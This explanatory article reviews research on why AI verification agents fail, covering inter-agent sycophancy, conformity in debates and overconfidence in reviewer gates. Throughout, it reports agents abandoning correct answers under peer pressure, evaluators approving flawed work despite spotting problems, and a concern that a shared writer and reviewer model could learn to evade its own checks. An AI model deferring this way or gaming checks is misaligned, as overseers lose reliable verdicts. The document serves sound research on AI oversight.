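# How sycophancy and overconfidence stop AI agents from checking one another's work

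## What verification agents do and what their usefulness assumes

An AI agent is a software system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the agent as scaffolding, which is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back, and supplies tools and some form of memory. With this scaffolding, an agent can do more than explain why a program is broken, as a chatbot would. It can open the files, edit them, run the program and try again.

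Organisations often split a task among several agents. In a pipeline, the agents work in turn, each using what the earlier ones produced. An author agent produces the answer, code or document, and a verification agent accepts or rejects another agent's work. The check is a gate if work cannot move on without that acceptance. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, distinguishes blocking gates from advisory reviewers and from agents that check their own work, and ranks gates as the strongest of the three. This ranking assumes that the gate blocks the work it should.

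For example, an online shop's software might charge a customer twice if she reloads the payment page. A writer agent receives the bug report and changes the code. A reviewer agent reads the change, may run tests, and either accepts the fix or sends it back. An approver agent then looks at the fix and the reviewer's verdict, and decides whether to release the fix to the live shop. The writer is the author agent, and the reviewer and approver are verification agents with one gate each. A person sees the fix only if the pipeline requires it.

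### Why builders add reviewers and approvers

Teams use agents to check code mostly because there is too much for people to read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. The reviewer they trained at OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, gives the same reason, reporting that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many changes were only skimmed. Once a team of agents was reading nearly every pull request, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic left approval of the changes to a person, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* lets a separate agent approve or deny requests for extra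 permissions that would otherwise wait for a human.

Builders also use a separate agent as the evaluator because agents are poor judges of their own work. In a March 2026 account of a pipeline that builds whole applications, Anthropic reported that agents grading their own output praised it confidently even when a human could see that it was mediocre. The pipeline's engineer found it much easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the generator self-critical. In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker in which the game did not respond to input, while a planner, a generator and an evaluator together built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The planner also enlarged the specification, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the evaluator alone. The evaluator also needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs it identified real problems, concluded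 that they did not matter much, and approved the work.

When AI-written code is reviewed at all, it is already usually AI agents that review it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% received no review. Of the 12,975 that did, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI agents. These counts imply that humans helped review roughly 16% of all the pull requests.

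The companies' figures show how developers respond to the problems AI reviewers flag, but not how much bad code the reviewers miss. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, and Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change the code in response to 52.7% of their reviewer's comments. Missed bad code is harder to measure because someone has to discover that it was bad. Trębacz and colleagues did test how many bugs their reviewer caught, but only among bugs that humans had already found. They also chose to miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a tool that raises too many. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, found that efficiency improved after AI reviewers arrived but review quality did not.

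### The arithmetic of a gate

A gate's true-accept rate is the share of correct work it lets through, and its false-accept rate is the share of wrong work it lets through. Both rates are needed because overall accuracy can be high even when the gate is useless. If 95% of the writer's fixes are right, a reviewer that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 95% of the time, but its false-accept rate is 100%.

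Suppose that half of the writer's fixes are right. The reviewer accepts every right fix and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 fixes, 500 right ones and 150 wrong ones pass, so 500 of 650, or 76.9%, of what passes is right. In general, if $p$ is the share of work that is right before the gate, $t$ the true-accept rate and $f$ the false-accept rate, then

$$\text{share right after the gate} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

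If the approver has the same two rates as the reviewer and makes its mistakes independently, it accepts all 500 right fixes and 45 (30%) of the remaining 150 wrong ones. The shop then releases 545 fixes, of which 91.7% are right. A third such check would raise the figure to 97.4%. Stacking checks looks attractive because no single check has to be very good.

Each gate multiplies the odds that a fix is right by $t/f$, the ratio of its true-accept rate to its false-accept rate, which here is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Even odds become 3.3 to 1 after the reviewer and 11.1 to 1 after the approver. A gate that accepts right and wrong fixes at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, however many fixes it rejects. Real gates also reject some right fixes, and these losses accumulate. Two gates that each have a true-accept rate of 90% discard 19% of the right fixes.

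How much a gate adds also depends on the writer. If 90% of the writer's fixes are right, the reviewer raises the share only to 96.8%. If 10% are right, the reviewer raises it to 27.0% and the approver to 55.2%, a large improvement that still leaves nearly half of the accepted fixes wrong. Anthropic's engineer found that when a stronger model arrived, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator already handled well, but still helped with tasks at the edge of the generator's ability.

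The calculation also assumes that rejected fixes are discarded. Most pipelines send them back for revision, so the result depends on how the agent that wrote the fix uses the criticism. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) varied the strength of the reviewing model in this kind of loop. A mid-tier reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any correct answers wrong. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers and doubled the cost of tokens, the units of text that users of a model pay for. A gate also cannot catch errors that arise after it. In the mathematical model of *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), some final work is wrong even when everything an agent inherits is checked perfectly, because the agent can add its own mistakes.

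### Three premises behind the 91.7%

The second gate improves results as much as calculated only if the approver judges the fix itself rather than deferring to its peers. The approver sees the reviewer's acceptance before it decides. If it accepts because the reviewer did, all 650 fixes go out and the share that are correct stays at 76.9%, even though each fix is logged with two approvals. Sycophancy breaks the assumption that the approver judges independently. The word usually refers to a language model's tendency to agree with its user, but here the model agrees with another agent.

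A verification agent's confidence also has to track correctness, because the agent accepts or rejects work based on how certain it is, even if nobody has written down a threshold. Suppose the shop's owner tells the reviewer to accept only fixes it is at least 90% sure of. That instruction protects the shop if fixes rated at 90% work about nine times in ten. But an overconfident reviewer that reports 95% certainty about fixes that work only 60% of the time will repeatedly accept bad code.

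A checker's errors also have to be independent of the author's errors and of the other checks' errors. For the two gates, independence means that the approver has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong fix whether or not the reviewer has accepted it. Independence from the author matters because the 30% has to hold for the mistakes this particular author makes. A reviewer that catches 70% of bugs in general may catch far fewer of the bugs that its own model tends to write. Shared training breaks this assumption. Trębacz and colleagues state that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, and say that they watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. Shared evidence can also make errors dependent. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that a large majority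 among agents that read the same wrong source may reflect a single mistake.

These assumptions can fail separately. An approver that never sees the reviewer's verdict cannot defer to it, but may still miss the same bug the reviewer missed because both run on the same model. Fixing one failure therefore may not fix the others.

### From debate to a catalogue of failures

The expectation that agents would filter one another's errors draws heavily on multi-agent debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the same question to several copies of a model, showed each copy the others' answers and reasoning, and asked it to update its own answer. They mostly used three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds. Debate raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%. A majority vote among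 agents that did not see one another's answers reached only 69.0%, so the exchange improved accuracy beyond what voting did. On grade-school mathematics, debate raised accuracy from 77.0% to 85.0%. Sometimes the group reached the right answer even though every copy had started with a wrong one.

Those gains are real, but they were on short problems and with a model that is now very old. Du and colleagues also observed that the agents were relatively "agreeable", which they thought might come from training on human feedback, and that prompts encouraging agents to be stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers. Builders mostly focused on the gains. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a recurring justification for multi-agent designs, which is that disagreement works as an internal check because peers object to errors that one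 agent alone would commit.

By 2025 there were enough of these systems to ask how they went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, meaning full records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. They built their taxonomy from the bottom up. According to the abstract for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* began with a close analysis of 150 traces, guided by expert human annotators, and arrived at 14 kinds of failure. Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM judge, which the team had compared with the human annotators, made it possible to label traces at the larger scale. (The percentages therefore depend in part on a model's verdicts about other models' work.)

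The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% of the failures and incorrect verification for 9.1%, or 17.3% together. Runs that stopped too early bring the verification category to 23.5%, which makes it the smallest of the three, although Meiklejohn calls it the largest. Cemri and colleagues also found that many of the verifiers made only superficial checks.

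The 17.3% counts cases where the check itself was the visible fault. It doesn't measure how many other failures a good check would have stopped, so it doesn't show that checking is a minor part of the problem. The taxonomy sorts failures by kind, so a run that fails because the writer agent misread its instructions counts under system design, even if a reviewer then passed the result. Any wrong output that leaves a pipeline with a working check has passed that check, however the original error is classified.

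Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, come closer to measuring that second quantity. They re-examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most from another public collection and a few from the traces that Cemri and colleagues released. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation that contradicted the error appeared in the record before the run failed. The agents did nothing with it in 88% of those cases, which is well over half of all the runs. An agent or a tool raised an alarm in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. A single LLM instance annotated each run, and a sample made up only of failures cannot show how often checks succeed.

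It is harder to tell from a trace why verification fails, though individual cases give some idea. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched failures in its own forecasting experiments to the taxonomy. On one question, agents criticised one another's estimates until a minority gave up its view. The paper groups this with cases where pressure to agree suppresses a correct signal. On another, the later stages of a sequential pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantive evidence.

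## Deference to other agents: what it is and how it is measured

Suppose the approver in the online shop rejects a fix, reads that the reviewer accepted it, and then accepts it too. The log records the changed verdict but not the reason for it. The reviewer's comments may have contained a good argument, or the approver may have been close to undecided when it rejected the fix. The approver may also have accepted the fix only because the reviewer had. This is deference, which means adopting another agent's position because that agent asserted it rather than because of the evidence for it. Researchers also call this inter-agent sycophancy.

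*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines deference as excessive agreement with another agent, in which the deferring agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned job. A debater defers when it drops a right answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a judge defers when it repeats a confident or well-phrased answer without assessing it. Because a transcript doesn't show an agent's motive, experiments measure proxies such as changed answers, matching answers, or another model's judgment of how independent the reasoning looks.

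### What deference is easily confused with

Sycophancy towards a user is different from deference to other agents. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six models discuss a user's wrong claim, and they state that their measures capture agreement with the user, not conformity to the other models. The two can combine in a real pipeline when one agent agrees with the user and the next agrees with that agent.

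Reasonable updating is harder to separate from deference, since a peer's verdict can be good evidence even when it comes without reasons. Suppose the approver thinks a fix has a 20% chance of being right, and the reviewer accepts every right fix and 30% of wrong ones, as before. The reviewer's acceptance should multiply the approver's odds by 3.3, which raises the chance from 20% to 45%. The approver should therefore become much more confident in the fix but still reject it, because it is more likely wrong than right. A second acceptance from an independent reviewer would raise the chance to 74%, enough to justify accepting the fix. If the second reviewer had merely copied the first, the approver should stay at 45%. Deference is moving further toward peers' views than their reliability and independence justify. Most experiments don't tell the agents how reliable their peers are, so it is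 usually unclear how far the agents should have moved.

Real uncertainty also makes answers easier to shift. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked each model every moral question 21 times to see how settled its judgement was. They then replayed conversations in which a user pushed back on the model's judgement, and compared each with an identical replay that left out the pushback. A mildly worded opposing opinion moved near-even judgements about 40 percentage points more than judgements on which all 21 answers agreed. But in the most easily moved models, about half of the total movement came from questions on which all 21 answers agreed, because there were so many of them.

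Agents change some of their answers even without seeing anyone else's. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and followed up the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When each copy was asked to reconsider alone, 37% of the answers changed. When each copy could see the others' answers, 47% changed, and more than half of those had also changed when the copy reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" only if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw one. That happened in 29.3% of the cases where the copy had kept its answer alone. The wording of the request also affects how many answers change. On a harder set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again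 and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider.

### Counting harmful and beneficial revisions

A flip rate does not measure whether the changes helped, even after the right control is subtracted. Suppose four approvers each judge 100 fixes alone, then judge them again after seeing the reviewer's verdicts. Each approver initially judges 60 fixes correctly.

| Approver | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Right at the end |
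|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 20% | 72 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20% | 60 |
| C | 16 | 4 | 20% | 48 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 60 |

Approvers A, B and C have the same flip rate, but A gains 12 correct verdicts and C loses 12. Final accuracy alone is also misleading, because B and D finish with the same accuracy even though B abandoned ten correct verdicts. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measures harmful and beneficial changes separately. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. A's harmful rate is 6.7% (4 of 60) and its beneficial rate is 40% (16 of 40), while C's rates are 26.7% and 10%.

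If $p$ is the share of answers that are right at the start, $h$ the harmful revision rate and $b$ the beneficial one, then

$$\text{share right after revision} = p(1-h) + (1-p)\,b$$

Revision improves an agent's accuracy only if $(1-p)\,b$ is larger than $p\,h$, where $p$ is the agent's accuracy before revision, $b$ is the fraction of its wrong answers that it corrects, and $h$ is the fraction of its right answers that it changes to wrong ones. To break even, an agent that is right 60% of the time needs $b$ to be 1.5 times $h$, and an agent that is right 90% of the time needs it to be nine times $h$. For the same $b$ and $h$, revising in response to peers is therefore more likely to make a verification agent less accurate if it was more accurate to begin with.

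The cleanest way to test for deference is to show the subject other participants' answers without their reasons. Solomon Asch did roughly this with people in 1951, and they went along with a unanimous group on about 32% of the trials in which it answered wrongly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the experiment for language models by showing each one seven earlier participants who all chose the same wrong letter and gave no reasons. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar test of 23 models whose weights anyone can download. A unanimous wrong group made these models abandon 22.8% of their right answers on multiple-choice questions, and 71.0% when they had to recall a fact without being given options.

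Qu and colleagues measured how often models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones after seeing their peers' answers. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered 2,500 questions alone and then saw answers from six simulated peers. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. Peers who all agreed on the right answer had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

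The gap is probably smaller than those increases suggest. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most support. This makes the baseline unusually low for harm and unusually high for benefit. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model got wrong at first are likely to be harder, and that answers without explanations may not give it enough information to correct itself. Models also varied widely around the average. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers, while Google's Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4%.

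Hao and colleagues found the opposite balance among real copies of GPT-4o. Where at least one peer had the right answer, agents that started wrong adopted it 33.1% of the time, and agents that started right switched to a wrong answer about 24.4% of the time, after adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's own answer. But about half of the agents that stood alone with a wrong answer and kept it had no correct peer to learn from. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 were corrections, 295 were new errors and 316 were swaps of one wrong answer for another. Whether peer influence corrected errors or spread them depended mostly on how many peers were right. When Hao and colleagues set the four peers' answers themselves, accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

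### Debate between copies of one model

In a debate, agents also read one another's reasons. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) formed teams of ten copies of the same model. Over three rounds in all, the copies answered a question, read one another's answers and shortened reasoning, and revised. The most common answer after the last round became the team's answer. Two controls separate the effect of peers from the effect of trying again. In self-correction, each agent received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own earlier answer. In the other control, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics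 and formal logic. The table shows accuracy after the third round and the share of right answers that debating agents abandoned in that round.

| Benchmark and model | Peer debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant text | Right answers abandoned in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 6.9% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 70.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 10.9% |
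| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 12.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 21.4% |

Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and did not beat it in any row, although the differences for Llama are negligible. On GSM-Hard, debate scored far higher than the 25.6% that a single Qwen agent got by answering once, but nearly all of that gain came from having several agents and several tries.

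Bertalanič and Fortuna's headline rates are weaker evidence of deference than this table. They report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority answer, a figure from Qwen on MMLU-Hard. But the measure appears to count every agent whose answer matches the majority's, including those that held it all along, and 87.2% of the Qwen agents already gave their team's most common answer before they had read anything. The difference in agreement between debate and self-correction is better evidence. After three rounds, 90.1% of these agents agreed under debate and 81.7% under self-correction. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Peers' answers made the agents agree more but did not make them more accurate.

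The figure of 70% of right answers abandoned comes from Ministral on GSM-Hard, where only 26.5% of agents matched the majority. Irrelevant text also made this model perform much worse, so much of the loss seems to come from trouble with long inputs rather than deference. Debate still hurt performance more than irrelevant text did. Of the cases that Ministral solved by self-correction but failed by debate, 96% had at least one correct agent at the start of the debate, and 56% had a correct majority.

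The "oracle gap" is the difference between how often at least one agent has the right answer and how often the vote does. It was also largest for Ministral on GSM-Hard, at 32.3 percentage points (53.0% against 20.7%). A large gap can also arise without deference. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger in all three models when the agents revised alone, as one would expect if isolated agents spread their answers over more of the four options, making it likely that at least one is right.

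Bertalanič and Fortuna also note that Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. At roughly 60% accuracy, the formula above gives 7.6 points gained and 7.7 lost, so these changes produced no net gain. The paper instead interprets them as a net gain that was then lost in the vote.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate among three identical agents with the same number of rounds of solitary reflection, using 2,400 questions and three open-weight models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. In one experiment, they made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their minds during debate, 65.4% already gave their eventual new answer at that point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their minds during reflection.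 The gap was smaller for the other two models (52.4% against 35.4%, and 48.5% against 12.6%). An agent's written explanation for siding with a peer therefore often does not describe how it reached the new answer.

Another experiment by Batra and colleagues suggests that this may not be pure deference. They showed Qwen agents either a peer's final answer without its reasoning or the reasoning without the final answer. The reasoning moved the agents' preference about twice as far (1.31 against 0.59 on a log-odds scale), so the agents responded to more than a bare assertion. The experiment does not show whether they responded to good reasoning or to anything that looked like reasoning.

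The effect on the groups is clearer. Compared with a vote on the agents' first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points in two models and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points in the third. Compared with reflection, it made all three agents agree on a wrong answer more often in every model, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. Batra and colleagues convert this into a number of effective independent voters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question, three agents are worth

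$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent ones. That is 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left three agents worth between 1.02 and 1.07, and twelve rounds of reflection left them worth 1.70 to 2.10. Someone who sees three matching verdicts after a long discussion has learned about as much as from one.

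### Weaker peers and agreeable peers

Mixing models of different ability in a debate doesn't reliably help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which was the weakest model. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and in four on grade-school mathematics. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A group with one agent of each kind improved on the same test, from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error, and the accuracy of a group with three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a percentage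 point on every task.

Overall, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to do so when no other agent shared their answer. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce the changes from right to wrong. Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone, so some of the changes may be the ordinary instability that Hao and colleagues measured.

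Yao and colleagues tested larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, in groups of two and three. Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Among cases where the agents disagree at first and at least one is right, it is the share that do not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. For two Llama agents on common-sense questions, the rate was 86.4%. It fell to 49.4% with three agents, and to 41.2% when two agents argued before a judge. The name is somewhat misleading, because a group of three that ends with two right agents and one wrong one also counts as a collapse, even though its majority vote is correct.

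They also asked GPT-5-mini to score how far each agent echoed the others. These scores correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned right answers. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, which includes agents that gave up a right answer to join their peers.

Yao and colleagues then used prompts to set each agent's agreeableness on a scale from 1, a "troublemaker", to 8, a "peacemaker". Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. The best pairs usually combined the two types, so Yao and colleagues concluded that moderate agreeableness is useful because it lets a debate move towards an answer. This is plausible, since an agent that never yields can't accept a correction, but the evidence is thin. The best of 45 combinations of Qwen agents scored 83.87% on common-sense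 questions, compared with 83.62% for the same pair without personality prompts. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on those questions, two troublemakers did best. Varying the judge's agreeableness made little difference, which is mildly encouraging for pipelines that end with a separate verification agent.

### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

If some agents defer more easily than others, their peers could give their answers less weight. Kasprova and colleagues tested this with six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. In every trial, a user endorsed a randomly chosen wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model said whether the user was correct. The models then saw one another's verdicts and answered again, for five rounds.

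The study scored each model's sycophancy in three ways. The agreement rate is how often a model endorses the user's wrong claim across all questions. Stance-change sycophancy is how often it does so on questions where it had chosen a different answer from the user's when asked neutrally. Confident sycophancy covers the same questions as stance-change sycophancy but averages the model's probability of agreeing, so a model that is 90% sure the user is right scores higher than one that is 55% sure. The stance-change measure is closest in form to deference because it requires the model to have held a different view first.

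Kasprova and colleagues computed the scores on a separate set of 250 questions and converted them to labels ranging from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". Each agent saw its peers' labels next to their verdicts. Accuracy fell during discussions without labels. Labels based on how each model behaved when asked alone made the final majority right 10.5 percentage points more often, and the smallest Llama model gained 22 points. The same labels raised accuracy by 14 points on 15 subjects not used in the scoring. Kasprova and colleagues also report that sycophancy across the group fell by 8.8%. More elaborate scores, which tracked how models behaved during practice discussions, did no better. Random labels in the same format gave more mixed results, so the gain doesn't come merely from mentioning sycophancy.

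This remedy is easy to apply because it needs only a few lines of prompt and no retraining. But the user in these trials was always wrong, so an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measures the false-accept rate but not the true-accept rate. The explanation of the labels also told agents that their peers had endorsed a user's "incorrect stance" in the past, which may encourage them to reject every claim. A fair test would include users who are right about half the time. The labels also rank models by how readily they yield to users, and a model that resists users might still defer to other agents.

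### Larger and newer models

Most of these rates come from small models. All of Qu and colleagues' results and the main results of Bertalanič and Fortuna come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the ten groups that Wynn and colleagues tested also contained only models of this size, and the models that Batra and colleagues used are barely larger. Companies that have agents review code use far stronger models, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to them.

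Size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the GSM-Hard experiment with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, 96.5% of agents ended in agreement under debate, compared with 79.3% under self-correction. Debate was again less accurate (58.6% against 63.0%). But a small model trained to reason at length before answering changed only 2% to 6% of its answers in each round, and debate raised its accuracy on MMLU-Hard to 90.0%, compared with 87.0% for self-correction. Both follow-ups used only 100 questions per benchmark, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

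Few studies have directly tested peer pressure on frontier models, the most capable ones available. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed to other participants, but only when their answer was plausible. Conformity was immediate and large when that answer was close to what the model would have said anyway, and negligible when it was far away. Ten participants were often no more persuasive than five. A frontier model is therefore unlikely to approve an obviously broken fix because its peers did, but more likely to approve one with a subtle flaw. The study suggests that a few agents could still lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps.

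Huang and Zhang tested how eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond to pressure from a user, not from other agents. They ranked the models by how often they gave way when the user stated an opposing opinion, and again by how often they gave way when the user only questioned the answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated, so no single score describes a model's deference. GPT-5-mini changed its moral judgements 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated an opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Similarly, the approvers swayed by a reviewer that says "this fix is fine" may not be the ones swayed by a reviewer that asks "are you sure?"

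User disagreement on arithmetic questions had opposite effects on two of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked the problem through again, and it gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new work, and it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Judged by flip rate alone, both models would appear to yield to pressure, although the pressure made Sonnet more accurate.

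## Why agents defer, and why general scepticism does not cure it

The usual explanation for deference is that developers train it into their models by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, RLHF rewards agreement as well as accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is the main source of this explanation, although its results were mixed. In a 52-billion-parameter assistant, sycophantic feedback and sycophantic answers became more common during RLHF, but the tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

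*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) argues that models already tend to defer before RLHF begins. If so, better RLHF data may not remove most deference.

### Deference before approval training

Kumarappan and Mujoo chose 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy. When asked alone, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B assigned more than 80% probability to the right answer on each one. Three other small models then wrote short, persuasive arguments for the same wrong answer, and the prompt ended with a statement that all three agreed. Llama had to answer with a letter, without reasoning first. When the arguments came in a user's message, 75.75% of its answers flipped. This rose to 97.75% when the same text appeared as Llama's own earlier output, and to 98% when it appeared as the result of a tool call.

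These percentages come from Llama's internal state, not from the letters it printed. An answer counts as flipped if the activity in a late layer is more like the pattern for the wrong answer than the pattern for the right one. With four wrong peers, the rate was about 80% when Llama had to start with a letter and 68% when it did not. Roughly one in five of the peers' arguments accidentally supported the right answer, and dropping the affected questions raised the 75.75% figure to 85.23%.

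To find out whether tuning causes the flips, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared tuned models from four families with their base models, which have only learned to predict text. They applied three forms of pressure to questions that both versions could answer. The base model flipped at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the clearest case, arguments presented as the model's own output flipped 92.0% of answers in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 37.9% in the tuned version. Both exceptions were in the Mistral family, where the tuned model flipped more often. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that alignment training "partially mitigates rather than causes" the weakness. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, had already found that instruction-tuned models conform less.

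This evidence doesn't fully rule out RLHF as a cause of deference. Tuning usually combines RLHF with an earlier step in which the model imitates example answers, so comparing base and tuned models can't show whether one step reduced deference while the other increased it. A base model may also change its answer for a different reason than a tuned model does. It is trained to continue documents, and when three speakers and a closing line all name answer A, the next letter is probably A. But in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the wrong answer overtakes the right one at nearly the same depth in the base and tuned versions, which suggests that the two versions share a mechanism.

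Kumarappan and Mujoo located that mechanism with activation patching. Llama processes text through 32 layers in sequence. They ran each question once alone and once with the peers' arguments, then copied the internal state at a single layer from the first run into the second and let the remaining layers finish. Copying at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, because later layers still received information from the peers' arguments. Copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost, so the peers' influence was complete by then. Most of the change therefore happens between layers 14 and 18. It comes through attention, which carries information from one part of the text to another, and hardly at all through the components that usually supply stored facts.

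They also conclude that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning instead of switching on a special circuit for agreeing. The evidence for this is weaker, because when they restored internal features that the pressure had dampened, the agreed wrong answer lost 15.6 points of probability but the right answer gained only 1.8. The rest of that probability went to other wrong answers.

### How approval training can still amplify it

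Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how RLHF can make matters worse without being the origin. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false claim in a share $q$ of its answers. In their idealised account of RLHF, the share after training, $q'$, satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Training multiplies the odds that a model agrees with a user's false claim by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers that agree with the user and $m_0$ is the same average over answers that correct the user. Here $r$ is the reward for an answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. If the base model agrees 20% of the time and $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, agreement rises to 33%. If $m_1$ is half of $m_0$, agreement falls to 11%. A model that never agrees with false claims stays at zero, so training can increase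 agreement only if the base model already shows some.

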